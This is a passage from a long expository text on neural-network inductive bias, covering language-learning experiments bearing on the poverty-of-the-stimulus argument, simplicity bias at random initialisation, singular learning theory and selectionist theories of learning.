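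### Longer training and a different objective

In 2023 Shikhar Murty and colleagues obtained the opposite result with transformers trained on invented English. Early in training, the transformers answered the familiar kinds of question perfectly. After much more training, they began to follow the hierarchical rule on the unfamiliar kind. The researchers called this structural grokking, after "grokking", the name for a network's improvement on new cases long after it has mastered its training examples.

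Long training was not the only difference from earlier work. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, noticed that Murty's team had also used a different objective, the quantity that training tries to improve. Suppose that a statement and its marker take up the first 11 tokens of a training example, and the question takes up tokens 12 to 21. A language-modelling objective adds up the loss over the whole sequence:

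*L* = −Σ log *p*(*s*ᵢ | *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ₋₁), for *i* = 1 to 21.

Earlier experiments used a sequence-to-sequence objective, which counts only the terms from *i* = 12 onwards, so the network receives the statement as input but is not penalised for failing to predict it.

Ahuja and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to compare five objectives on five tasks, including forming questions in English and German and turning active sentences into passive ones. Only language modelling consistently led to hierarchical rules. Another objective used the same kind of transformer but omitted the loss on the input sentence, so the architecture alone can't explain the difference. The difference probably arises because a network can copy or rearrange a sentence without representing how its phrases fit together, whereas representing that structure helps it predict each word of the input.

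Training networks to predict what comes next changed the rule they learned, even though the sentences stayed the same. Since this kind of prediction is not specific to language, the result weakens the case for a built-in grammar based on McCoy's and Yedetore's negative results. It does not solve the problem for networks trained on children's speech, because Yedetore's first experiment already used next-word prediction. The successful transformers also had 50,000 practice questions built from a tiny vocabulary, which is far tidier input than any child hears.

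Ahuja and colleagues found that the hierarchical rule and its rival coexisted inside these networks throughout training. By removing selected attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between words, they uncovered smaller networks that followed each rule. Which rule a network follows overall can also be unstable, as Tian Qin and colleagues reported in 2025.

Pretraining can also give a model a bias toward hierarchical generalisation. Mueller and Linzen (2023) describe earlier results in which transformers trained from scratch failed to generalise hierarchically, while some pretrained on large amounts of text, including T5 and BART, succeeded after fine-tuning on the same kind of ambiguous examples. These pretrained models acquired their bias from much more text than a child hears.

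### Parasitic gaps

Simple questions may be too easy a test of grammar. In "I know who you talked with yesterday", "who" belongs with an empty position, or gap, after "with". English forbids gaps in certain places, which linguists call islands. The subject of a clause is often an island, so "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" is ungrammatical. A second gap, after "annoy", makes the sentence acceptable: "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon." Linguists call the gap inside the island parasitic because it depends on the second.

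Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy found that networks learn many facts about gaps and islands, and concluded that the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument fails for this part of grammar. Lan, Chemla and Katzir replied in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (2024) that these tests had left out the difficult cases. They tested seven models on 8,064 sets of sentences with parasitic gaps. After "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy", a model should give "soon" a higher probability than "you".

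None of the models did this even half the time. GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, was right in 40.9% of cases, and the best of the others in 18.1%. But "annoy you" is a common phrase, and a model might know the rule while still favouring familiar words. Lan and colleagues therefore measured the preference for the gap,

Δ = log *P*(soon | beginning) − log *P*(you | beginning),

and asked whether it was larger after a beginning with "who" than after a similar beginning without it ("I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy"). By this standard GPT-3 and another very large model, GPT-j, did well. A transformer trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia, about eight years of a child's input, succeeded in only 14.4% of cases.

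To test whether the failure lay in the network or in its data, Lan and colleagues retrained the Wikipedia transformer with 200 artificial sentences added, simpler in structure than the test sentences. Its score on the second measure rose from 14.4% to 65.5%, so the network could use such evidence when it was present. This is the best support for nativism among the network studies, because it suggests that the original text contained too little evidence for this learner. The support is still weak, because the retraining used one random seed and the score on the first measure rose only from 1.3% to 5.3%. A better learner might also have found indirect evidence in Wikipedia that the transformer missed.

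Even if parasitic gaps test adult knowledge, which draws on more than eight years of language, GPT-2 had more data than an adult and still scored below 80% on the easier measure. It trained on about 8 billion tokens, whereas a thirty-year-old has heard about 330 million words at the 11 million a year that Lan and colleagues assume.

### A benchmark at the scale of childhood

These studies differ in training text, objective and scoring method, so their results are hard to combine. In 2026 Yang and colleagues introduced PoSH-Bench, short for Poverty of the Stimulus Hypothesis Benchmark, to test four parts of grammar in the same way: yes/no questions, islands, reflexive pronouns such as "herself", and the restriction on "wanna". Each of its nine subcategories has 500 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model passes a pair if it predicts the grammatical sentence better than the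 other, so guessing would score 50%. For questions, the ungrammatical sentence is the one the linear rule would produce.

Yang and colleagues built training sets of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. Estimates of how many words a child has heard by the age of five range from about 6 to 60 million. Roughly three quarters of the text in the three smaller sets is transcribed speech, including film subtitles and conversations with children, and the rest is mostly simple writing. They stripped these three sets of sentences that give direct evidence for the correct rules for questions and reflexives, preferring to remove too many rather than too few. They also made versions with this evidence restored at its natural rate, and separate sets of Wikipedia text. They trained transformers, LSTMs and a 5-gram model on each set. The 5-gram model predicts a word from the four before it and cannot represent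 phrases.

The table below gives the transformers' scores in per cent. The 100-million-word text still included its direct evidence. The last column shows the scores of GPT-2, which has the same architecture as the larger transformers and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

| Part of grammar | 10 million words | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
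| Yes/no questions | 55.7 | 54.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 78.7 |
| Reflexives | 52.8 | 57.6 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 70.1 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 43.6 |

All four scores are above chance at 10 million words, by a statistical test, even without direct evidence. Yang and colleagues take this as a challenge to the claim that only innate syntax could make up for the missing evidence. But the transformers learned almost nothing about Chomsky's own example from child-sized input. A model that reliably answered 11% of the question pairs correctly and picked at random on the rest would score about 55.7%. The score also falls as the text grows, and at 100 million words it no longer differs reliably from chance.

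The 5-gram model's scores cast further doubt on two of the results. At 10 million words it scored 60.7% on questions, better than the transformer, and 77.4% on "wanna", almost the same as the transformer. It can't represent phrases, so a high score on these items doesn't require a grasp of structure. Its "wanna" score also depended heavily on small changes in the text, falling from 74.6% on the 50-million-word set without direct evidence to 5.8% on the version with that evidence restored. The island and reflexive results are more convincing because the 5-gram model did much worse than the transformers on them.

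The scores behind those averages vary widely. At 100 million words, the transformers scored 91.1% on reflexives in sentences like "The boy said the girl likes herself", where the pronoun must refer to the nearer person. They scored only 55.1% on a harder group, in which some sentences put an irrelevant noun between the pronoun and the person it refers to. Matching the pronoun to the nearest noun would produce much the same pattern, since it gives the right answer for the first type of sentence but only some of the harder group. The transformers may therefore have learned another linear rule that happens to do well on average.

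Restoring the direct evidence made no consistent difference. At a rate of about 0.2%, some 3,000 of the 1.4 million sentences in the 10-million-word set could decide between the question rules. The transformers scored 55.0% on questions when trained with these sentences and 55.7% without them. Counting such sentences, as Pullum and Scholz and their critics did, therefore does little to predict what a network will learn. The kind of text mattered more. Transformers trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia scored 60.4% on questions, against 51.9% for those trained on the child-like text, perhaps because encyclopedia articles contain longer sentences with more nested clauses. The Wikipedia-trained transformers did much worse on "wanna", which hardly occurs in Wikipedia.

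Yang and colleagues also tried adding a bias to small transformers trained on 10 million words. They tested three:

- **Nested brackets.** The network first trained on strings of matching brackets, which have nested structure but no words or grammar.
- **Phrase structure.** During training, the network learned to pay attention to words in a way that matched their distance in a parse of the sentence.
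- **Limited memory.** The network at first attended mostly to recent words, and this restriction faded as training went on. The idea comes from the hypothesis that children's short memories help them by hiding complexity.

The phrase-structure bias gave the best results on three broader tests of grammar, followed by limited memory. On PoSH-Bench the gains were smaller and inconsistent. Phrase structure helped with questions and reflexives but not islands, which improved when brackets and limited memory were combined. This fits poorly with the simplest nativist account, in which one preference for hierarchy explains all the classic cases, but does not rule it out, because each bias had only one implementation, with one set of training choices.

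### Networks compared with children

The training sets were about as large as a child's input, but children learned more from theirs. In the studies that Yang and colleagues collect, children's accuracy on reflexives rises from 57.5% at about four to 89.4% at about six. The transformers reached only 73.1% with 100 million words, more than a six-year-old is likely to have heard. For islands formed by a noun with a relative clause, children improve from 55.3% to 92.5% between the ages of three and five, while the transformers reached 65.4%. On another kind of island, the transformers scored 73.5% with 10 million words, which is between the scores of three-year-olds (67%) and four-year-olds (78%).

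These figures come from different tasks, so comparing them is misleading, especially for questions. Crain and Nakayama's younger children had to produce a whole question, which they would almost never get right by guessing, while the transformers only had to choose between two. The children's 38% correct therefore doesn't mean they did worse than the transformers, which got 55.7%. None of the children's errors was the one the linear rule predicts, so judged by which rule they followed, they were far ahead of the networks.

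Nativists can fairly say that networks succeed only with more data than children have. GPT-3 trained on roughly 2,000 times as much text as a ten-year-old has encountered, by the estimate that Kuribayashi and Baldwin cite. OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every subcategory of PoSH-Bench when asked which sentence was grammatical. This result shows that a network can learn these distinctions from some body of text, but not that a child's input is rich enough to learn them. The training text for such models also presumably includes linguistics books that discuss these sentences.

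Their opponents can reply that a network's inefficiency is not evidence of a missing grammar. A network starts from random weights and learns from words alone, while a child hears intonation, sees what people are doing and wants to be understood. The gap between them could come from any of these differences, or from the child having a better general method of learning. The image experiments give this reply limited support, since pictures helped only when they were very simple.

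### The bias of a general-purpose network

Even a network that matched children exactly would not refute minimal nativism, since the network has a bias too. But it would be evidence against the claim that the bias must be specific to language, because a bias toward predicting the next item, or toward keeping internal values within limits, would apply to any sequence.

It is less clear whether today's networks are neutral about language. Lan and colleagues point out that engineers developed them over decades partly to do well on text, so any hidden linguistic bias probably favours human grammar. Their failures are therefore stronger evidence than a neutral learner's would be, and their successes are weaker evidence. But the transformer also works well on images, which suggests that much of its bias is not specific to language.

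Ahuja and colleagues looked for a general preference that could explain their result. For a simple agreement task, they wrote some grammars that follow the hierarchical rule and others that follow the linear one, and scored them for fit and brevity as Perfors and colleagues had done. Language-modelling transformers tended to generalise hierarchically when the hierarchical grammar scored better, but did not follow the hierarchical rule in a case where the linear grammar scored better. The evidence is a correlation across a few artificial data sets, with hand-written grammars, but it suggests that these transformers favoured hierarchy only where it gave the simpler description of the data.

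## The preference of untrained networks for simple functions

Ahuja and colleagues measured simplicity in transformers already trained on sentences, so their result mixes the networks' own bias with the effects of the data. Researchers can isolate the networks' own bias by drawing a network's weights at random, recording which function it computes, and repeating. If a function comes up often, a large share of the possible weight settings produce it, so a training method that searches those settings is more likely to find it.

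### Drawing weights at random

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this with a small network that takes seven yes/no inputs and gives a yes/no answer. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ such lists, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The network could compute almost all of them. If they were all equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly not produce the same function twice.

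In the experiment, some functions came up repeatedly. When the researchers ranked the functions by frequency, the function at rank *r* had a probability close to 1/(*r* ln 2¹²⁸), or about 1/(89*r*). By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 0.011, compared with 3 × 10⁻³⁹ under a uniform draw. Drawing the weights from different distributions made very little difference.

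The common functions were also simple. The standard measure of a function's simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints its list of answers. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so the researchers used an approximation from data compression, Lempel–Ziv complexity, which roughly counts the new patterns that appear as one reads through the list. A list that alternates between yes and no has very few, while a list of coin tosses has many. Every function with a high probability had a low complexity, in line with a bound that Dingle and colleagues had derived in 2018 for a wide range of systems:

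*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*).

Here *P*(*f*) is the probability that random weights produce the function *f*, *K*(*f*) is its approximate complexity, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the network but not on *f*. If *a* is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound on *P*(*f*).

The bound comes from a counting argument. Suppose *f* has a probability of 1/1,024. At most 1,024 functions can be at least that probable, because probabilities add up to one. Anyone who knows how the network works could list those functions and identify *f* by its position in the list, which takes 10 bits. So *f* can be described in about 10 bits plus the bits needed to describe the network. A function that needs a much longer description must be less probable than *f*.

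The bound limits how common complex functions can be but doesn't guarantee that simple ones are common. A network that produced all 2¹²⁸ functions equally often would also satisfy it. The evidence that real networks are biased therefore comes from the experiment. Using a different measure of complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues also found a strong correlation between probability and simplicity in a larger network that sorted 1,000 photographs.

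### Weakening the bias

A correlation between simplicity and probability doesn't show that the bias is why networks generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested whether it is by varying the strength of the bias in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). They used networks whose units apply the S-shaped function tanh. When the random weights of such a network are drawn from a wider bell curve, small changes in the input have chaotic effects on the output, and the preference for simple functions weakens. The researchers compared networks whose weights had a standard deviation of 1 with networks whose weights had a standard deviation of 8.

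Each network trained on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and was tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance. The strongly biased networks made far fewer errors than the weakly biased ones on simple target functions, but both did badly on very complex targets. The strongly biased networks tended to learn functions simpler than the target, while the weakly biased ones tended to learn functions more complex than the target.

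Even in the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. Most draws still gave a complex function, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with each extra bit, the two effects cancel, and random weights are about as likely to give a simple function as a complex one. This was nearly true when the weights had a standard deviation of 1. At a standard deviation of 8, the probability of each function fell too slowly to offset the growing number of functions.

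Bayes' rule connects this bias to what a network learns. If a training set *S* has no errors and the learner must fit it exactly, then every function that fits has the probability

*P*(*f* | *S*) = *P*(*f*) / *P*(*S*),

and every other function has a probability of zero. *P*(*S*) is the chance that random weights fit all of *S*. The data remove functions, and the original bias determines the odds among those that remain. Mingard and colleagues used this reasoning to predict how complex the functions learned by gradient descent would be, and the predictions matched the main trends for both kinds of network.

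*P*(*S*) also limits how badly such a learner can do. Valle Pérez and colleagues apply a known theorem which implies that, with a probability of at least 1 − *δ* over the choice of *m* training examples, the average error *ε* satisfies

−ln(1 − *ε*) ≤ [ln(1/*P*(*S*)) + ln(2*m*/*δ*)] / (*m* − 1).

Suppose there are 64 examples, *δ* is 0.05, and one random network in a million fits them all. The right-hand side is (13.8 + 7.8)/63 = 0.34, so the average error is at most 29%. If the network had no bias, it would fit 64 yes/no labels with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, and the limit would be 56%, above the 50% expected from guessing. However, the theorem assumes that the learner picks at random among the weights that fit, which gradient descent may not do.

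Louis (2024), one of the researchers behind the random-weights experiment, separates two hypotheses. The first is that random weights favour simple functions and that this helps networks generalise. The second, which is much more controversial, is that this is the main bias and the training algorithm adds only small corrections.

### Random networks that fit the data

The most direct test is to train networks without gradient descent. Chiang, Ni and colleagues did this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), using a method they called guess and check. They drew every weight at random between −1 and 1 and kept the network only if it classified all its training images correctly. The method uses no gradients, so any success must come from the architecture and the distribution of the weights.

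Guessing a network's weights at random until it fits the training data is practical only for tiny data sets. A network with no preference among labellings would need about 2³², or 4.3 billion, guesses to fit 32 images with two possible labels. The researchers therefore used between 2 and 32 images and a network called LeNet, which has more than 10,000 weights. LeNet was large enough that it could have classified all its training images correctly and all 10,000 test images wrongly. Even so, the guessed networks did about as well on the test images as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which computes each step from a few examples.

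Chiang and colleagues explained this with the volume hypothesis, which holds that solutions that generalise well occupy much more of the space of possible weights than solutions that don't. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes it as the idea that, after the loss, relative volume is the main factor determining which networks gradient descent produces. The relevant volume is the total for all solutions of similar quality. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that each region of solutions can therefore be small, as long as there are many of them.

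The researchers compared guessed and trained networks only when both had a similar loss, after adjusting for the size of the weights. They mention this weakness in the slides of a talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*. Without the restriction, SGD would have done "much much better" than guessing, because most guessed networks had a high loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a more serious problem with the comparison by Chiang and colleagues, whose SGD networks had barely trained. Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 16 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 7. With weights that started between −1 and 1, SGD reached an average accuracy of 83.6% and guess and check reached 82.8%. With a standard choice of smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check hardly changed. The scale of the weights makes no difference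 to guessing, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number does not change which label this kind of network chooses. Scale matters to SGD because large weights produce extreme outputs, so once the network classifies its training images correctly, the loss is already close to zero and training almost stops.

Peleg and Hein also ran SGD on guessed networks that already fit the data, and this improved the networks' test accuracy in almost every case. This is strong evidence that gradient descent has a useful bias of its own, at least for small data sets. Making the networks wider improved the results of SGD but mostly left those of guess and check unchanged, so the benefit of width came from the training algorithm. Making them deeper tended to worsen both, which suggests that the effect of depth came from the architecture.

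Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion closer to Chiang's for larger data sets in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. They used a method from physics to estimate how much of the weight space corresponds to each level of accuracy. In many of their tests, the typical network with a low training loss generalised as well as or better than one trained with carefully tuned SGD. In one case the advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

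Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the size of the data set explained the disagreement. They trained networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1 to sort images into ten classes. Guessing weights would have taken far too long, so they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. To visit all combinations equally, the walk must more strongly avoid those with more weight settings, so the strength of the avoidance shows how many settings each combination has. The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, for the simplest of their three networks. The "random" column gives the most common accuracy among networks that fit all the training images.

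| Images | Number in training | Random | Gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 9.1 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture's bias becomes more important as data increase. The accuracy gap between trained and random networks shrank in most cases, although for a deeper network on digits it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. But the gap would tend to narrow anyway, because both methods get closer to 100% accuracy with more data. On digits, the random network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing,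 the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The clothing results therefore support the conclusion better than the digit results do, although the ratio for digits also fell when the researchers used SGD instead of ordinary gradient descent.

A mathematical result from October 2026 explains why random networks that fit the data generalise at all. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a large network of width *W* and depth *D*, and suppose that a smaller one, of width *w* and depth *d*, could compute the true function to within a small tolerance. They choose the large network's weights uniformly from all settings that fit *n* examples. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which it errs is then at most of the order of

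*wdWD* / *n*,

leaving out logarithmic factors and the sizes of the input and output. The proof shows that the small network can be built into the large one in an enormous number of ways, because most of the extra weights can vary without much effect on the output. Together these settings outnumber the ones that fit the examples and generalise badly. For a small network of width 5 and depth 3 inside one of width 100 and depth 10, *wdWD* is 15,000, while the large network has about 100,000 weights. Doubling the width doubles the first number and roughly quadruples the second, so extra size costs less than a count of weights suggests.

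This proves that a network can generalise without help from its training algorithm when a small enough network can fit the data. Real training algorithms may still help, and Peleg and Hein's results indicate that they do. The best reading of the evidence is that the architecture gives networks a substantial bias toward functions that generalise, and gradient descent adds to it.

### Simplicity against accuracy

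So far the competing functions have all fit the training data exactly. Often one rule is simpler and another is more accurate, and a learner has to trade one against the other. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a formula for this trade-off. It applies to a Bayesian learner, which gives each setting of the weights a probability based on how well it predicts the data. For a region of weight space, the free energy is approximately

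*F* = *nL* + *λ* ln *n*.

The terms are as follows:

- *n* is the number of training examples.
- *L* is the average loss per example at the best weights in the region, so *nL* is the total loss.
- *λ*, the learning coefficient, measures how quickly the volume of good weights shrinks as one demands a loss closer to the best. A low *λ* means that many nearby settings work almost equally well.
- ln *n* is the natural logarithm of *n*.
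- *F* measures how improbable the region is. The learner favours region B over region A by odds of e^(*F*_A − *F*_B) to 1, so a lower free energy is better.

The simplest case has a single weight *w*. If the loss near its minimum is *w*², the weights with a loss below *ε* lie between −√*ε* and √*ε*, a range of width 2*ε*^(1/2). If the loss is *w*⁴, the width is 2*ε*^(1/4). For *ε* = 0.0001, these widths are 0.02 and 0.2. The exponent of *ε* is *λ*, which is lower for the flatter minimum (1/4 rather than 1/2). More generally, the volume of weights with a loss within *ε* of the minimum shrinks roughly as *ε*^*λ*. With *n* examples, an extra loss of *ε* on each adds *nε* to the total, so weights whose extra loss is much above 1/*n* have little influence on the result. The remaining volume is about (1/*n*)^*λ*, and its negative logarithm is *λ* ln *n*.

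In a classical statistical model, *λ* is half the number of weights. In a neural network it can be much lower, because the weights can change in many ways without changing the function. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to the theory, argues that networks with a huge number of weights are therefore not really overparametrized.

Suppose that solution A has a loss of 0.010 and a *λ* of 50, while solution B has a loss of 0.012 and a *λ* of 20. With 10,000 examples, ln *n* is 9.21, so

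*F*_A = 100 + 460.5 ≈ 560 and *F*_B = 120 + 184.2 ≈ 304.

B is favoured by an enormous margin although it is less accurate. As *n* grows, A's advantage in total loss, 0.002*n*, grows faster than its penalty of 30 ln *n*, and the two are equal at about 182,000 examples. The odds change abruptly, from nearly two billion to one in favour of B at 170,000 examples to almost five million to one in favour of A at 190,000. A learner of this kind can therefore switch from a simple rule to a more accurate one just by receiving more data of the same type.

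More data do not cause such a switch between coextensive rules. Their losses are equal, so the first term cancels and the odds in favour of the rule with the lower *λ* are roughly *n* raised to the difference in *λ*. If the difference is 30 and there are 10,000 examples, the odds are about 10¹²⁰ to 1. More examples of the same kind strengthen the preference, whether or not the favoured rule is the one the designers wanted.

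The formula is an approximation for large *n* and leaves out smaller terms, which can matter when two solutions have similar free energies. It also describes a Bayesian learner, while gradient descent follows one path through the weights and may stop before it finds the region with the lowest free energy. *λ* depends on both the architecture and the data, so nobody can determine it from a verbal description of a rule.

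### What counts as simple

A bias toward simplicity predicts which rule a network will adopt only if we can tell independently which rule is simpler. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. A translator can convert programs from one language to another, so a function's complexity in the two languages differs by at most about the length of the translator. That difference matters little for long programs, but it can reverse the order of short rules. If the translator takes 100 bits, a 20-bit rule in one language can be more complex in the other than a rule that took 30 bits in the first. Goodman's speakers of "grue" and "green" are in this position, because each group's language states its own rule more briefly.

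The same problem arises for functions of seven yes/no inputs. One such function answers yes when an odd number of the inputs are yes. A formula that may use "exclusive or" (one or the other, but not both) can express this function using each input once, for seven uses in all. A formula limited to "and", "or" and "not" needs at least 49, as V. M. Khrapchenko proved in 1971. If complexity is measured by how often changing one input changes the answer, no function is more complex, because every such change does so. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several complexity measures and found that they correlate but differ in which regularities they detect. They left open which one best captures the regularities of real data.

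Each architecture in effect has its own description language. Wilson and Frank's transformers favoured the rarest letter, while their convolutional networks favoured the fifth letter. The explanation could be that the first rule is simpler for a transformer and the second for a convolutional network, but someone would have to measure simplicity separately, for instance by drawing random weights. Otherwise "simpler" means only that the network learned the rule, and the explanation is circular.

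### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

Pretraining can change what is simple for a network, and people's ideas of simplicity are a poor guide to the result. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, introduced a test called an inductive-bias probe to measure this acquired bias. They start with a theory of which facts about an input matter, and call those facts the input's state. In a board game the state is the position on the board, and for a planet it includes masses, relative positions and velocities. They fine-tune the pretrained model on many small artificial data sets in which the answer depends only on the state, and examine its answers to new inputs. A model that has learned the theory should give the same answer to inputs with the same state, and over many data sets should usually distinguish inputs with different states.

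The researchers trained a transformer on ten million sequences of planetary positions simulated with Newton's laws. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an *R*² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. But on the probe it often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

They next fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the gravitational force, which by Newton's law is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. A program then searched for the formula that best described the transformer's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and none resembled Newton's law. A comparison model that received the true state as input recovered the correct law every time.

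One law that covers every solar system is far shorter than five unrelated formulas, so a bias toward what physicists find simple should have led the transformer to Newton's law. The strange formulas shouldn't be taken literally, since a search program will return a formula for any set of poor predictions. The transformer also failed for a physical reason: a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. Tracking mass would therefore have helped the transformer little in training, but it later needed this quantity, which the comparison model received directly.

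The researchers' tests on the board game Othello avoid this difficulty, because the list of moves so far fully determines the board. A transformer pretrained on 20 million games chose legal moves about 90% of the time. On the probe, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, about the same as a transformer that began the small tasks with random weights (0.71). For telling different boards apart, the pretrained transformer scored 0.62 and the other scored 0.84, so pretraining had made it worse at this.

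The likely reason is that different boards can have the same legal moves. All five architectures that Vafa and colleagues tested were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right moves. A list of legal moves contains less information than the whole board but is enough for choosing a legal move. A bias toward simplicity could therefore have produced this result by leading the network to a simple description of its training task rather than of the game.

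## Selection as a rival explanation

The Othello networks learned what helped them choose legal moves and little else. Selective accounts of generalisation start from observations like this. They hold that training strengthens the components that help, and that the model follows the rule of the strongest component. These accounts developed separately in immunology, neuroscience, psychology and the study of complex systems, and they don't form a single school.

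### What counts as selection

The population geneticist George Price gave the most general definition, in an equation that Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, apply to the brain:

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = cov(*w*ᵢ, *z*ᵢ) + E(*w*ᵢ Δ*z*ᵢ).

Here *z*ᵢ measures some trait of item *i*, *w*ᵢ is the factor by which the item grows, and a bar marks an average. The covariance is the change due to selection, because it is positive when items with more of the trait grow faster. The other term is the change due to alterations in the items themselves.

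Suppose a network has two equally strong components, one for the hierarchical question rule (*z* = 1) and one for the linear rule (*z* = 0). Training triples the strength of the hierarchical component and leaves the linear one unchanged. The average growth factor is 2 and its covariance with *z* is 0.5, so the average trait rises by 0.25, and the hierarchical component has three quarters of the total strength. Training might instead have rewired the linear component until it followed the hierarchical rule, without either component growing. The covariance would then be zero, and the network would have learned the rule without selection.

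Selection needs variation (components that differ), persistence (components that remain recognisable after an update) and differential growth (some components growing more than others because of their effects). Persistence alone is not enough. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, recalls the example of a stick pinned to a rock in a stream by the backwash it creates. The stick persists because of its own effects, but it has not outcompeted any rival.

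Training by gradient descent can meet all three conditions. Random starting weights and earlier training produce different components, each update changes the weights only slightly, and components that lower the loss tend to grow. This growth can compound, as population growth does. If a component's strength *s* is the product of two equal weights in successive layers, one small step raises *s* by about 2*ηgs*, where *η* is the step size and *g* is how much the loss falls per unit of added strength. If two components are equally useful, the one that starts stronger therefore gains more at every step.

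In gradient descent, unlike in biological evolution, components do not copy themselves and changes are not blind. A mutation arises whether or not it helps, while gradient descent calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss. Reinforcement learning is closer to evolution in the second respect, because the model's outputs vary at random and reward then makes some of them more probable.

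### From antibodies to brains

Biologists used to contrast selection with instruction. When a foreign molecule, called an antigen, enters the body, the immune system produces antibodies that fit it. According to a leading theory of the early 1950s, cells used the antigen as a template to shape the antibody. In 1955 the immunologist Niels Jerne proposed in *The Natural-Selection Theory of Antibody Formation* that the body already has antibodies of many shapes and that the antigen only increases production of those that fit.

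Jerne's 1984 Nobel lecture, *The Generative Grammar of the Immune System*, describes the version of selection theory that immunologists came to accept. Each B cell, a type of white blood cell, carries receptors of one shape. An antigen stimulates the cells whose receptors fit it, and these divide and secrete matching antibodies. An animal can make more than ten million different antibodies, enough to respond even to molecules that chemists have only just synthesised.

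Jerne had suggested in 1967 that the brain might work in the same way. *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection* (Cziko, 1995) quotes a passage in which he listed four cases where biologists first proposed an instructive theory and later replaced it with a selective one: the origin of species, bacterial resistance to drugs, enzymes that appear when a cell needs them, and antibodies. "Perhaps learning is not learning either", he added.

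The neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux developed this suggestion for synapses, the connections between nerve cells. In the theory of selective stabilisation, which he and colleagues published in 1973, a growing brain forms more synapses than it keeps. Activity stabilises some of them and the rest degenerate, so experience removes connections rather than specifying new ones. In 1987 Gerald Edelman, who had moved from immunology to neuroscience, proposed selection among whole groups of neurons, in which groups that respond better to a stimulus get stronger synapses and other groups get weaker ones. Edelman held that every selective system needs a source of diversity, a way to test the variants and a way to amplify the successful ones.

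Selection is not necessarily an alternative to innate knowledge. The cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini used it in the 1980s to defend nativism, arguing that if experience can only select, whatever a child ends up with must already have been in the child's repertoire. Cziko objects that the immune system does not work this way. Most of the variety in antibodies arises during an animal's life, as cells reshuffle and mutate pieces of DNA, so the genes it inherits do not specify each antibody. By Piattelli-Palmarini's reasoning, Cziko says, someone who knew the 35 or so characters in which *Macbeth* is printed would already know the play.

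Ellerman (2014), in *Four Ways from Universal to Particular*, counts Chomsky's early theory of language learning as selective, but not his later one. In the early theory, the child's mind compares whole candidate grammars and keeps the best. In the later theory, the child is born with general principles and a few open settings, such as whether a verb comes before its object, and a simple sentence like "John saw Bill" is enough to fix one. Ellerman does not count this as selection because the mind never holds a set of rival grammars that experience narrows down. Selection is thus a claim about how one candidate prevails, not about where the candidates came from.

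### Growth and copying

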